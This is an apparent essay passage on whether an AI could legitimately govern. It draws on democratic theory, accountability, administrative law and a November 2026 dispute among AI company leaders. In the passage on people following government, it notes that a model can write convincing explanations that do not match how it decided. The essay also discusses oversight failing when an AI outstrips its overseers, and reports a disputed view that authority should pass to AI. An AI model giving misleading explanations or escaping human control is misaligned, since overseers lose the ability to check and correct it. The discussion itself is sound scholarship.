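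Caplan is right that a majority alone gives no better claim to rule than knowledge does. A human mayor with 51% of the vote could take the same house, and the family might have voted for someone else. But Estlund's case for democracy doesn't rest on majorities alone. He argues that democratic laws bind people because democracy tends to make better decisions than chance, and the best decisions of any procedure that all reasonable people could accept. This defeats the argument that an AI should rule because it decides better, but it leaves open whether an AI could ever rule, since all reasonable people might one day accept one.

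### Government that people can't follow

Danaher applies Estlund's reasoning to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even if every decision is good.

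Danaher compares this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a saucepan. The workers know this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that citizens could end up in the same position, knowing that a system catches tax cheats but not why it picks one person over another. He thinks treating people as equals requires letting them examine and criticise the factors a system uses, though not every detail of the computation.

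The second premise is weaker for chatbots than for the data-mining systems he had in mind. The family could question the AI mayor about the flood channel for as long as they liked, and would probably learn more than from a human mayor with ten minutes to spare. However, a model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its decision. Better tools may help people check whether an explanation is accurate. Rost thinks a system poses a structural problem for legitimacy if no human mind could follow its reasoning even when fully visible, but not if people simply can't see into it yet.

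In the 2016 case State v. Loomis, Wisconsin's supreme court faced the first kind of problem, because the maker of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, kept the tool's workings a trade secret. The court let judges consider the score in sentencing, but they had to be warned about the tool's limits and could not let the score determine the sentence. This compromise depends on judges being able to form their own view of a defendant, which would be much harder if the adviser were far more capable than they were.

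Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling such systems. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and they may avoid some human prejudices, so he thinks a society has to weigh these gains against the loss of understanding. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that secrecy makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of officials' obligations to the public. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations in the same sense. But the city that installs it does, so the family could still complain that the city owed them reasons and left the job to a machine that couldn't give any.

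### Decisions that may need a person

Engin and colleagues argue that certain decisions need a person however capable machines become. Their "Non-Delegable Core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. The order to demolish the house arguably involves all four.

Engin and colleagues argue that authority is legitimate only if somebody is accountable for it, meaning somebody whom others can punish, remove or overrule. In their view, a machine can record and explain its decisions but can't bear responsibility for them, so a person must take part in making them. Reviewing the results afterwards isn't enough, and neither is having a second AI check the first, because that still leaves nobody responsible. They accept that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to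 inspect and challenge, but reply that these advantages improve decisions without making anyone accountable for them.

They also expect better technology to make the problem worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify overruling it. Their example of weak human control is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay welfare. The government gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. It took a royal commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

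The core is too broad. A speeding fine is coercive, but a camera and a table of fines can settle most cases without injustice, as long as drivers can appeal to a person. Engin and colleagues argue that writing the rules is not enough human involvement, because the rules for core decisions can't anticipate everything. That is a good reason to involve a person in taking a family's home or placing a child in care, but a poor one where the rules do anticipate nearly everything.

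Judges and central bankers usually don't stand for election, so being unelected can't be what disqualifies an AI. But they are still people whom someone appointed and can remove, at least for serious misconduct. Juries are a harder case for the Non-Delegable Core. Jurors generally give no reasons and can't be punished for an honest mistake, yet their verdict can send someone to prison. Estlund uses the jury as his model of legitimate authority. He argues that its verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, because a trial is a reasonably good way of finding the truth.

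Defenders of the core can reply that accountable people surround the jury, such as the judge who runs the trial and the court that hears the appeal. But a city could surround an AI with accountable people too, without requiring them to make every decision themselves. A better reply may be that jurors are the defendant's equals and could one day be on trial themselves. The family might accept losing their house if neighbours who live under the same rules made the decision, but resent the same decision from an AI that has no home to lose. This argument is about equality rather than responsibility, so improving the AI wouldn't answer it.

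Electing the AI would answer some of the objections. If Wyoming changed its law and Cheyenne voted the AI in, residents could trace its power to their votes as easily as they can trace a human mayor's. The family could no longer object that nobody had authorised it, but they could still object that there was nobody to hold to account. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what accountability requires.

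### Reasons, challenge and consequences

Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into three parts. A decision-maker must be open about what it does and why, must justify itself to a body that can question it, and must face consequences for doing badly.

An AI can meet some of these demands. It can give reasons for every decision, though someone has to check that they are the actual reasons for the decision. It is also easy to challenge. If the family shows that the surveyor measured the wrong plot, the AI can reconsider within minutes, whereas a human mayor may defend a mistake to save face. But the same model may repeat its error on appeal, so an independent body has to hear appeals.

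Imposing consequences on an AI is difficult because it has no salary to lose, and it is doubtful that shutting it down would punish it. Still, some purposes of punishment don't require a decision-maker who can suffer. Replacing a bad model protects residents from further bad decisions, as removing a bad mayor does. Fear of punishment makes officials more careful, and developers can try to get the same effect through training. But an AI can't give the family a person who admits having wronged them and suffers some consequence for it. The city can apologise and pay compensation, as it would for a faulty bridge, but the family may feel that this is different from having the person who took their house face them.

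Rost worries most that all three parts could fail at once. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but a parliament can still question its governor and appoint someone else. If three independent checks each miss a bad decision one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. When an AI is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on their same limited ability to tell a good decision from a bad one. If that ability fails one time in ten, all three checks may fail together just as often.

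### Blame without control

Suppose the mayor is an ordinary AI and it has the wrong house demolished. The developer says the city used the model for a purpose it wasn't built for. The city's buyers say the model passed its tests, the department says it followed the manual, and the official who signed the order says the model recommended it. Each may be partly right. When nobody seems fully responsible for a serious wrong, there is a responsibility gap. Engin and colleagues warn that accountability can be lost this way among the people who design, buy, use and oversee a system.

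A city might fill the gap by naming an official who answers for every order. This gives the public someone to blame, but the official may have had half a minute per file, no access to the survey and a manager who asked for an explanation of every refusal. Blaming that official is unfair and protects the people who set the deadline and chose the system. Someone who merely obeys a chatbot can be formally responsible without having had any real control.

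Matching responsibility to control is fairer. The council answers for what it allowed the AI to decide, managers for the time and information they gave their staff, and the vendor for faults it hid or should have found. The official answers for a particular order only if they had the means to check it and the power to refuse. The city can compensate the family before arguing about fault, so that the family doesn't have to work out which of four organisations to sue. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly held that responsibility stays with the body to which the law gave the power.

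The responsibility gap is thus largely a practical objection, and good rules can narrow the gap. The objection also hardly applies to the perfect mayor, which never demolishes the wrong house. If the family still has a complaint, it must be about the mayor's power over them rather than who is to blame for a mistake.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that understand their subject better than the legislature does but may not share its aims. Caputo uses American administrative law, the rules that govern such agencies, as a guide to delegating to AI.

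An AI would first need a clear mandate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Under a similar test, a city could tell an AI to "decide permits for garden sheds under the attached rules" but not to "govern Cheyenne well." An agency also doesn't have the final say on how far its powers extend, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. A city could likewise have a court, not the AI, decide what the AI's mandate covers.

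Courts also review how an agency reached its decision, which lets them oversee experts without being experts. They can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones invented later. In the flood channel case, a judge who can't model a river could still check that the AI had considered the family's objection and the alternative routes. Caputo thinks tools for inspecting a model's workings might eventually make such checks more reliable for an AI than for an agency, since nobody can inspect an official's thoughts.

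An office that can't explain each decision in detail can still take the steps Abiri recommends: publish stable principles for what a system will and won't do, send short letters with reasons in important cases, and guarantee a second look by someone impartial. These measures suit a limited mandate better than a general one. A page of principles can describe how a system handles shed permits, but residents would learn very little from principles broad enough to cover everything a mayor does.

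### Delegation that voters can undo

The family may still object that a perfect mayor leaves them unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never misuses it, so someone with a kind master is still unfree. As Rost applies the idea, a benevolent AI ruler would dominate its citizens unless they could effectively contest and control what it did.

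Much of this objection disappears if the residents can remove the mayor. Even if they keep it for 50 years because they like its decisions, it governs by their continuing choice. If they can't remove it, they depend on its staying good. A single vote can't make permanent rule legitimate in the same way, because the vote binds people who never took part. For example, if residents vote from age 18 to about 78 and all age groups are the same size, a third of the voters at the end of a 20-year mandate will have been too young to vote on it.

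In ancient Rome, the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost notes that the arrangement relied on social pressure and on credible consequences for a dictator who stayed on. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to last and grow, as they did in many countries in the twentieth century.

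A city can use the same device by letting an AI's authority expire every two years unless the council renews it. This is safer than authority that continues until the council cancels it, because if the council does nothing, power returns to people. The AI shouldn't write the report that the council uses to decide on renewal. Rost adds that overriding the system must not require abilities that the people overriding it lack.

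The legal right to end the arrangement is of little use if the city can no longer govern without it. A council whose experienced staff have all left may renew the mandate every two years because it has no alternative. Engin and colleagues regard this as a matter of legitimacy as well as convenience, because a decision made today can take choices away from people who had no say in it.

Supporters of the AI can object that if it really does govern better, removing it would lead to more deaths. That harm would be serious, and a council that ended the mandate out of irritation would deserve blame for it. But the same argument would justify cancelling elections whenever a good government seemed likely to lose. People who accept elections accept that voters may replace a better ruler with a worse one, partly because nobody can be trusted to decide when voters have lost the right to choose.

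### What people would accept

Sociologists often use "legitimacy" to mean whether people believe that a government has the right to rule, which is easier to measure than whether it does. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make policy decisions. The survey was done before chatbots were in wide use, so it shows more about dissatisfaction with politicians than about any system people had tried. Supporting the idea in a survey is also much easier than voting for it, and only 3% of Cheyenne's primary voters chose Miller.

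Neither figure shows whether an AI would have the right to govern, because people can be wrong about who has that right. But their beliefs matter in practice, because governments rely on people to obey most laws without being forced. Abiri warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if the public didn't recognise its authority.

### The dispute of November 2026

The question reached the heads of the leading AI companies in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the news site Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees close to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, think people will and should hand authority over to superintelligent AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. The report relied on unnamed sources, and an Anthropic spokesperson disputed it, saying that Amodei has consistently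 supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

Competitors had already opposed such a transfer without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both quotations appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

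Amodei replied on 26 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". His reasoning is close to Estlund's. Supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks legitimacy and self-determination should come first even if it is true. In the extract in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he writes that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

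The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address some of his earlier remarks. In a New York Times interview in February, he spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give people orders. That remark predicted AI leadership without recommending it, and Amodei distinguishes governing people from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" while doing nothing different in their own products.

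Judging by their public statements, none of the three wants an AI to rule. They differ more over how much automation is compatible with human control, and each runs or works for a company that sells automation. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less so for much of what a government does. A model can decide a benefit claim from beginning to end, but deciding it is also an exercise of power over the claimant. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he wants governments, society, AI companies and individuals to share the decisions about how much autonomy AI should have, depending on the use. That may be sensible for a car or a drug, but for benefit claims it would give the company that sells the model a say in how much public power the model exercises.
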